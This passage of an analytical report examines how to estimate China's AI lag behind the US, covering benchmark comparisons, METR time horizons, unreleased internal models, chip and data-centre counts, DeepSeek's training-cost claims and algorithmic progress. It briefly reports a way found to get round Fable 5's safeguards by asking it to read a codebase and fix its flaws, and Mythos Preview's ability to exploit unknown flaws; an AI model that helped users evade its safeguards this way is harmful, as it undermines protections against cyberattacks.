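Other estimates from 2026 range from near parity to a gap of most of a year. Epoch AI compares the two countries' models on the index that Anthropic adapted. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) both report Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate, which expresses the gap as a percentage. The China Daily article also quotes Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives the most pessimistic figure for China, a forecast from late November.

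| Estimate | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January | 7 months on average since 2023 | Combined benchmark score |
| CAISI, April | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks, two of them held out |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Step 17 against step 28.5 of 32 | Simulated cyberattack, no figure in months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | 9% in May, 6% in June, about 3% by October | Difference in performance |
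| Mozilla | 4 months | Chinese open-weight models |
| Zhang Yaqin, October | 2 to 3 months | Expert judgement |
| Ahmed, November | Up to 9 months | What may happen next |

The percentages are the easiest to misread, because the same lead in capability produces a smaller gap on easier tasks. Suppose the leader's odds of success are always 14 times the rival's, as in CAISI's comparison of GPT-5.5 and V4. On a task that the rival solves half the time, the leader is 43 percentage points ahead. On an easier task that the rival solves 95 per cent of the time, the leader succeeds 99.6 per cent of the time, a lead of less than five points. The percentage gap will therefore shrink as a set of tests becomes easier for the models, even if the rival gains no ground. China Daily cites Stanford University's AI Index for a lead of only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. A month later, CAISI found a lag of eight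 months, but both figures could be correct.

According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level of an American model within 93 days on one index. On a second index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points. Because the first comparison is with one American model rather than the leaders, the 93 days do not measure the gap to the frontier. To convert the 11 to 12 points into months, an analyst would need to know how many points the leaders gain in a month.

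Testers also differ in how hard they try to get the best out of a model. CAISI ran V4 with the settings DeepSeek recommends and checked that it could reproduce one of the company's own scores. But for tasks with many steps, it ran every model in the same basic agent software and capped the amount of text each could process. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably for such reasons. Equal conditions make the comparison fair but do not show the most a model can do. An army that wanted to use V4 would write software to suit it and pay for longer runs. A state judging the threat would want to know how V4 would score with that effort, which could be well above the published score.

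The date of a comparison matters because developers release models at intervals. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model that is four months behind the frontier and then nothing for half a year. If the frontier keeps moving at a steady pace, the developer's best public model is ten months behind just before its next release. An analyst could then publish "ten months" one week and "four months" the next, even though neither side's pace had changed. Including other Chinese developers' releases reduces some of this fluctuation, and fitting a trend line through many models reduces it further, but a headline about one new model usually reports the gap when it is near its smallest.

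CAISI estimated how old the American models were that V4 had caught up with, and got eight months. Ahmed's nine months is a forecast of how far Chinese models may fall behind under export controls, difficulties with their chips and American measures against distillation, so the two figures don't show that the gap has grown. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives some reason to expect delays. On 19 November, a US rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot's plans said that losing this access entirely could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. In the example above, a one-year interval would leave the developer 16 months behind just before its next release.

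Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the release may now slip into 2027. In the same week, the company released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size. A forecast based on delayed projects could miss this kind of improvement.

A lag measured while both countries are racing also doesn't predict what would happen if one slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this point about a possible American slowdown. Part of China's capability comes from its own chips, staff and data, and part from American models and hardware, so some of its progress might slow along with America's. A deterring state faces the same problem when it tries to predict how soon a rival would recover from sabotage.

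CAISI's estimate is the most useful of these for placing a Chinese model relative to a dangerous threshold, because it includes unseen questions and gives weight to hacking and long software tasks. But it covers only models on sale in April 2026, not those either country had yet to release.

### When the models outrun the tests

A rival's lag behind the leader does not show how far the rival is from a threshold that neither may have reached. METR's time horizon is a scale that does not depend on another country's models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software-based tasks. It had been about an hour in March 2025.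 On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

Hours are an uneven unit for measuring AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for AI. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

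The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if the human times are systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, though it could still be biased if the people who attempted the hardest tasks were unrepresentative.

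An analyst can therefore trust METR's scale more for how fast models are improving than for how capable a given model is. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. If the error is the same for Chinese and American models, it cancels out when an analyst compares them, but not when the analyst estimates how far either is from a fixed threshold, such as a horizon of one working month.

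METR's November results also show that the best models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on the coding and optimisation tasks. GPT-5.5 had already scored between 96 and 100 per cent on CAISI's three mathematics tests in April, so those tests could not measure most further progress. The leader reaches the maximum score first, and a rival whose scores are still rising then appears to catch up. New tasks can reveal the gap again, but somebody has to write them and find experts willing to spend days on each.

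Models remain weaker on tasks that have no answer to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer than checkable ones to choosing a research direction, which people still mostly do. An outsider can test a rival's released model on them, but the result depends on the opinions of a few expert judges, and there is no long record of earlier scores to use in estimating a gap in months.

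## Allowing for models the rival has not released

A test of a released model shows what its developer could do some time ago. By the time outsiders run the test, the developer's staff may be using a better model, and the difference between the two models is the developer's unreleased lead. An analyst who ignores this lead will place the rival too far from the threshold. Outsiders have few ways to uncover the lead while the better model stays inside the company.

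### Why developers keep new models to themselves

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. They spend much of that time testing. Developers save several versions of a model during training, check for dangerous skills and bad behaviour, and give outside testers access. Some faults appear only when staff use the model for real work.

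A lab also has reason to delay a release because chips serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged less than half as much as for the model's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. But it still planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it once it had enough capacity.

A developer may also gain more from using a model than from selling it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, predicted that companies would deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. In its summary, Apollo adds "and maybe exclusively". Skilled AI researchers are a company's scarcest resource, so a model that can do their work speeds up the development of the next model, and competitors cannot see this happening. But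 sales pay for chips, and a company that never releases its best work may lose customers to one that does. Events since then better support the prediction that internal use would come first than the suggestion that it might be exclusive.

### Two dated cases

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives an exact date for the start of internal use. Early signs in training worried the company, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Further testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. Anthropic therefore offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive work under Project Glasswing. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction, so an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy.

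| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since first wide internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | 0 |
| March | Fortune magazine reports that Anthropic is testing it | 1 to 5 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces it and names partners | 6 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access from about 50 organisations to about 150 more | 14 |
| 9 June | Fable 5, a model of similar strength, goes on general sale | 15 |
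| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 on a government order | 15 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 18 |

The delay was therefore six weeks to the limited release and 15 weeks to the general one. Both figures are probably a little low, because the engineers who trained the model had versions of it before 24 February. The 15-week figure also spans two models. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, as "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. The 15 weeks is therefore best read as how much later the public got roughly the same level of capability as Anthropic's staff.

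Even the general release did not give outsiders that level of hacking ability. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cyberattacks, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A foreign government that bought access and tested Fable 5's hacking skills would mostly have been testing Opus 4.8. The American and British institutes that assessed Kimi K3 could compare it with American models whose safeguards were off, but a rival state would have to get around those safeguards.

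News of Mythos Preview's existence leaked before its test scores did. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) reports that Fortune's story in March pushed down the shares of cybersecurity companies. Anthropic's researchers were already working with the model by then. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sped up AI training code about 52 times on a standard exercise, compared with about three times for its best model of May 2025. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

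*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, because what a company does with its unreleased models affects which models it can sell later, and when. In the time-left formula, an unreleased model therefore puts the rival's present position closer to the threshold and may also raise the rival's speed.

OpenAI provides an earlier case, though its end date is less exact. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The model scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. In the announcement, which Simon Willison reproduced on his AI blog, OpenAI's Alexander Wei said that GPT-5 was coming soon but that the company would not release anything as good at mathematics "for several months".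 Anyone who tested GPT-5 on its release was therefore testing a model that OpenAI had already surpassed, at least in mathematics.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that Wei's colleague Jerry Tworek said a public release was possible by the end of the year. The Decoder later reported that Tworek had promised a "much better version" in the coming months. If a company keeps improving a model before releasing it, the public never gets the version that staff first used, so the delay between internal use and release has no exact length. Tworek also said the olympiad result involved little specialised training, so it was probably a sign of broader progress, though outsiders could not tell from one contest how much broader.

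### A withdrawal that had nothing to do with capability

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export-control powers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that to comply, it had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer.

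The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other models on the market, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

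An analyst who judged American capability by what was on sale would have recorded a fall on 12 June and a recovery on 1 July, although Anthropic's engineers could build the same things throughout. The government also affected OpenAI's timing. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). A late or narrow release can therefore result from officials' worries, and is weak evidence that the developer has slowed down.

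The order was aimed at foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to tell its American users from the rest, it could have kept serving them while foreign testers had no access. To an analyst in Beijing, the model would then have been much like an unreleased one.

### How much progress a delay hides

If a developer's models all wait about the same time before release, its unreleased lead is:

unreleased lead = delay × speed

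If the developer releases models after a three-month delay and progresses at twice the 2024–25 pace, its internal models are ahead of its public ones by six months of progress at the 2024–25 pace. Mythos Preview's delay was 15 weeks, or about three and a half months, so Anthropic's lead was about seven months of progress if it was moving at roughly double speed, as METR estimated for the period after October 2025. If the developer speeds up from twice to four times the 2024–25 pace, the lead from a three-month delay grows from six months of progress to 12, but outsiders see no change in the time each model takes to come out.

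The delay also shortens the deadline. In the earlier example, a rival 24 months of progress short of the threshold and moving at double speed would arrive in 12 calendar months. If the analyst measured that distance from a released model, and the rival's internal models are six months of progress ahead, the true distance is 18 months of progress and the rival arrives in nine calendar months. At a constant speed, the time left shrinks by exactly the length of the delay, which here is three calendar months.

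An error of three months is tolerable in a 12-month forecast. But if the best released model is only 8 months of progress short of the threshold, the analyst expects the rival to reach it in four months, when the rival will actually reach it in one. A state that needed two months to prepare a cyberattack on the project would be too late, even if its tests of the released model had been perfect.

Any single figure for the delay is only a rough guide. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of an unusual jump in hacking ability, so 15 weeks may be long for an ordinary model. A cautious analyst could use a range of six to 15 weeks. At double speed, that gives an unreleased lead of about three to seven months of progress. The next model's delay could still fall outside that range, especially if its developer finds it more dangerous or more useful for research.

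### American and Chinese release habits

The leading American companies sell access to their best models but keep the weights private. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have instead published the weights of their leading models, and have tended to do so quickly. The difference affects any comparison of the two countries, because a gap between release dates also reflects how long each side waits. If both delays are steady, then in calendar months:

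true gap = gap between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If American developers wait three and a half months to release a finished model and Chinese developers wait two weeks, the true gap is 4 + 3.5 − 0.5 = 7 months. The gap would be larger in hacking, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag between releases at six to seven months in October.

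By the same formula, a Chinese developer would need to have held a model back for seven and a half months to be level with the Americans, using Epoch AI's four-month gap, or eleven and a half months using CAISI's eight-month gap. These are two to three times the delay before Fable 5, and the developer would have had to keep the secret while publishing weaker models under its own name. That makes hidden parity unlikely for companies that depend on their public releases. A smaller unreleased lead is almost certain, though, because Moonshot and its competitors also have to test their models before publishing them.

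Signs that Chinese developers are waiting longer to release models are hard to interpret from outside. Z.ai's delayed flagship, GLM-5.5, could be finished and in use by its staff, or unfinished because Z.ai lacks chips. The reported effect of American chip restrictions on Chinese developers makes a shortage plausible, but only internal test scores or a well-placed source could show which explanation is right. A secret state project's progress would be even harder to estimate, because if it never released anything, outsiders would have no release date to work back from.

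Chinese developers could stop publishing their models' weights. Doing so helps a follower win users who would otherwise pay for a stronger American model, but a developer that took the lead would be giving away an advantage. Beijing could also restrict foreign access to the best Chinese models, as Washington briefly did with Anthropic's. The gap between releases would then widen even if Chinese research had not slowed, and American officials could mistake secrecy for failure and miss a warning.

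American companies could begin releasing their models with less delay. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models of Mythos's class within six to 12 months, or roughly nine to 15 months after its own staff began using one. Once competitors have similar models, a company that holds one back protects the public less and loses more sales. If American companies did release their models sooner, China would appear to fall further behind on charts of released models, even if nothing had changed in either country's laboratories.

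### What developers must disclose, and to whom

Maheshwari and colleagues explain that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI require frontier developers to plan how they will manage the risks of internal use, and to write reports on their safeguards and the remaining dangers. Under SB 53, large developers send summaries of their assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Reports under the EU code go to the European Commission's AI Office.

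Quarterly reports can miss a great deal at the current pace of AI development. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview to itself and its testers for six weeks, a period that could fit between two reports. Anthropic's own February risk report covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6, even though staff began using Mythos Preview that month. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would tie disclosure to the event regulators care about.

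Companies also have some room to decide which models count as deployed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* warns that the rules blur the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment". A model that writes most of a company's code and runs its experiments could be described as either. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) try to make the duty more specific by listing what developers should reveal about an internal model's capabilities, uses and safety measures, and about the company's oversight of it. They also weigh the risks of revealing each. A foreign analyst would learn most about the unreleased lead from the capabilities and uses, so developers have good reason to give those details to regulators in private.

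The American federal arrangement is formally voluntary and covers the period just before release. Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the executive order of 2 June 2026, which directed national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers may ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to fall under the framework, and the review before release lasts up to 30 days. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

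By 10 May, thirty days before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's staff had been using a model of similar strength for 75 days. In practice, the government knew sooner, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to government testers before announcing it. Beijing had no such access. It could learn from Fortune in March that the model existed, and in April it could read the test results Anthropic chose to publish. To learn more, it would have needed a spy, a leak or a cooperative partner in Project Glasswing.

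## Checking a rival's chips and cost claims

A rival can keep a model secret, but outsiders can measure some of the chips, buildings and electricity used to train it. These resources limit how large a model the rival could train and how many experiments it could run, so measuring them helps outsiders estimate how fast the rival can progress more than how far it has already come.

### Counting the chips

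Chinese companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up the compute Chinese companies obtain through every route and estimated a total of about 2.8 million units, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

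| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The range for legal purchases is narrow because the sellers are listed companies that publish their sales. There are no such figures for smuggled chips, so Isabel Juniewicz, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), started from indictments and press investigations. The publicly alleged cases came to nearly 300,000 units by the end of 2025. Juniewicz guessed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling comes to light, which allows an eightfold difference in the implied total. Juniewicz then combined this with an estimate based on the number of dealers in China and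 their sales, and arrived at 660,000 units, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

A single court case can change such estimates. Zakaria's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

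The largest and least certain item is compute outside China. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Carrying the data to the chips avoids most of the delay in sending it back and forth. That delay is why Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use distant chips for large training runs.

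In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China's AI companies need to train and serve their models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, and neither author had seen the other's number. Corvino allows that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China. That is fairly close to Zakaria's total without the chips abroad, which is 9 per cent of the world's stock. With them, it is 14 per cent.

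Peak arithmetic speed is also an imperfect measure of what a chip can do. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as 0.15 of an H100, yet Zakaria thinks it may be the better chip for serving customers. Huawei's chips may fall short of their specifications in practice. Even an official total can be ambiguous. A reader of Zakaria's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2025. That is 0.8 million H100-equivalents if the officials counted 8-bit operations, but 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit operations, which chips perform at half the speed.

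### Estimating a data centre's capacity from above

AI chips give off so much heat that most large data centres have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof. An analyst can count these in satellite images and estimate each unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the next two steps:

computing power in megawatts = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ overhead

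number of chips = computing power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server

The second step requires knowing which chips are inside. Analysts usually infer this from what the owner was buying at the time.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Analysts judged that a building was running because its structure was finished, cars were parked outside and satellite images showed the coloured smears that spinning fans leave. Their estimate of the site's computing capacity rose from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents between May and August 2026, when another building started up. The site now has about 170 megawatts of power for computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

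Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. For Horinger, that means roughly 120 to 240 megawatts. Misreading the equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI's analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside. Smaller sites are easy to miss, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

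Satellite images are better at checking builders' claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in the United Arab Emirates whose builder announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August.

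### Why a building does not show what its chips are doing

Spinning fans show that chips are hot, but not whether they are training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. Outsiders may also not know who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site with about 123,000 H100-equivalents that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses. Identifying the owner would not always reveal the user, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI.

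A national chip total is a poor guide to the size of the strongest single project. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 60 per cent of Zakaria's figure for all of China. Chinese companies divide their chips among many developers and a large customer business. If Beijing ordered them to pool their chips for one secret project, that project's computing power could grow severalfold without a new building for satellites to find.

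### Testing DeepSeek's $5.6 million claim

Developers also publish claims about how little compute they needed. The best known is in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes the model that DeepSeek later developed into R1, its first widely known reasoning model. R1's release in January 2025 shook financial markets and, as Arnold recounts in AI Frontiers, surprised senior American officials.

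DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It counted its use of them in GPU-hours, meaning one chip working for one hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, so the total is not a record of what DeepSeek spent. At $3 an hour, the total for the same run would be $8.4 million.

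An outsider can check the GPU-hours against the size of the model. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights. V3 has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", which means that it activates only some of them, 37 billion, for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about:

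6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That total, spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, is about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, so DeepSeek's chips were running at 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak, or 35 per cent of their 16-bit peak. V3's training used a mixture of number formats, so the fair utilisation figure is somewhere between the two. A figure in that range is plausible, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

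Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives Llama's training time as 30.84 million GPU-hours, which is also 11 times V3's. DeepSeek's chips therefore did about as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's, and its saving came mainly from a model that needs less arithmetic per token rather than from running chips implausibly fast.

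The check can rule out a figure that is impossibly low, but it cannot confirm that a possible figure is true. Even at their 8-bit peak, the chips would have needed about 460,000 GPU-hours for pre-training, so a claim of 400,000 would have been false. But if DeepSeek had secretly used five million GPU-hours, its chips would have run at 9 per cent of their peak, which is wasteful but possible. Anyone can count the parameters in V3's published weights, but outsiders have to trust DeepSeek on the number of training tokens. The claim was credible for one training run, and DeepSeek never said it covered more.

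### What the figure left out

DeepSeek said that its $5.6 million total excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. Gregory Allen, an analyst who testified to Congress about DeepSeek, said that hundreds of experiments came before the successful run. The total also excludes failed runs, salaries and the cost of buying the chips, though it includes a rental price for using them during the two months of training. V3's post-training looks especially cheap because DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the total excludes the cost of training that model.

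The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. OODA Loop quotes a lower figure from the same analysis, about $1.3 billion for servers, including more than $500 million for the chips. SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The same machines also handled trading, customers and research on other models, so their total cost is not the cost of V3. But 20,000 chips could supply all of V3's GPU-hours in under six days, so a figure like DeepSeek's would leave out most of the fleet's work in any year, including the experiments that lead to the next model.

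### R1 and the models of 2026

In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in the journal Nature that training R1 had cost $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. That figure covers only turning V3's base model into a reasoning model. Adding V3's training brings the total to nearly $5.9 million, 20 times as much, which still excludes the cost of research.

An analyst can repeat the FLOP calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro without a cost claim. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 49 billion active parameters, and The Decoder reports that DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures together and then by six gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3's total. At V3's efficiency and price, pre-training would cost roughly $16 million. The estimate omits post-training, which took less than 0.2 per cent of V3's GPU-hours but may have taken a far larger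 share of V4's, since developers now rely on it more heavily.

Claims about other recent models are harder to check. *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reported that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as their foreign competitors, but the leading American companies do not publish the parameters, tokens and GPU-hours needed to test that ratio. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, used export-controlled Nvidia hardware. If the allegations are true, counting only Moonshot's legal chips would make its methods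 look more efficient than they were.

### What a low cost says about distance from the frontier

An accurate cost figure shows how easily someone with the same knowledge could repeat the work. V3's pre-training would take about 33 hours at Horinger if Huawei's chips were as efficient as DeepSeek's H800s, and about a week if they were only a fifth as efficient. An analyst using satellite images would have almost no chance of telling that week from any other. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could also fit in an ordinary data centre that nobody was watching.

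The training cost figure does not show how advanced the model is. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out months earlier. Reaching a given level gets cheaper as methods improve, so a follower can spend much less than the leader did and still be behind. Testing the model is a better way to judge its level than auditing its training cost.

A low cost also doesn't show how fast the developer will move next. It could mean that the developer has unusually good methods and will soon catch up, or that it has too few chips to attempt anything larger. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes V3 as evidence that progress could continue even if compute stopped growing. Allen accepts that DeepSeek's efficiency counts somewhat against export controls, but rejects the conclusion that frontier developers no longer need huge numbers of chips.

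DeepSeek's behaviour supports Allen on this point. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. Oladimeji (2026), in *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*, relays a Bloomberg report that the company wants a one-gigawatt site partly running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. By Epoch AI's usual estimate, a site of that size costs about $30 billion, more than 5,000 times the figure for V3. If DeepSeek can fill the site with good chips, it could run far more experiments than in 2024, and an analyst who had projected its speed from the V3 budget would have badly underestimated it.

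## Correcting for better algorithms, which no chip count shows

Even an accurate count of a rival's chips understates what they can do after a year or two, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data as well as better code. Analysts combine hardware and methods by multiplying them:

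effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Analysts measure the efficiency gain against the methods of a chosen reference date. If newer methods need half the compute to reach the same score, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If methods become three times as efficient in the same year, effective compute grows 15-fold, and an analyst who counts only chips misses the factor of three.

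### The 2024 estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models, most of them from other researchers' papers published between 2012 and 2023, and recorded how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted versions of a known formula:

prediction error = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

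N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants. Their preferred version also increases N and D by a fixed percentage for each year that passes, as if newer models had more parameters and text than they do. The rate of increase is the estimate of algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

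With a halving time of 8 months, algorithms become 2^(24/8), or 8, times as efficient over 24 months. A monitored data centre with the same chips could then do as much as one with eight times as many chips could at the start. With a halving time of 14 months the multiple would be about 3, and with one of 5 months about 28.

Even this range may be too narrow. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI article by the study's lead author, Anson Ho, gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, recalculated with updated data. Over two years, that compounds to between about 2 and 4,000 times. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Ho concedes that this is false, and cites a critic's argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

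### Why newer estimates range from 1.6 to 10 times a year

Epoch AI's later work points to faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to 179 models to estimate how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same score. Its main method gives a sixfold reduction a year, and an alternative gives 20-fold.

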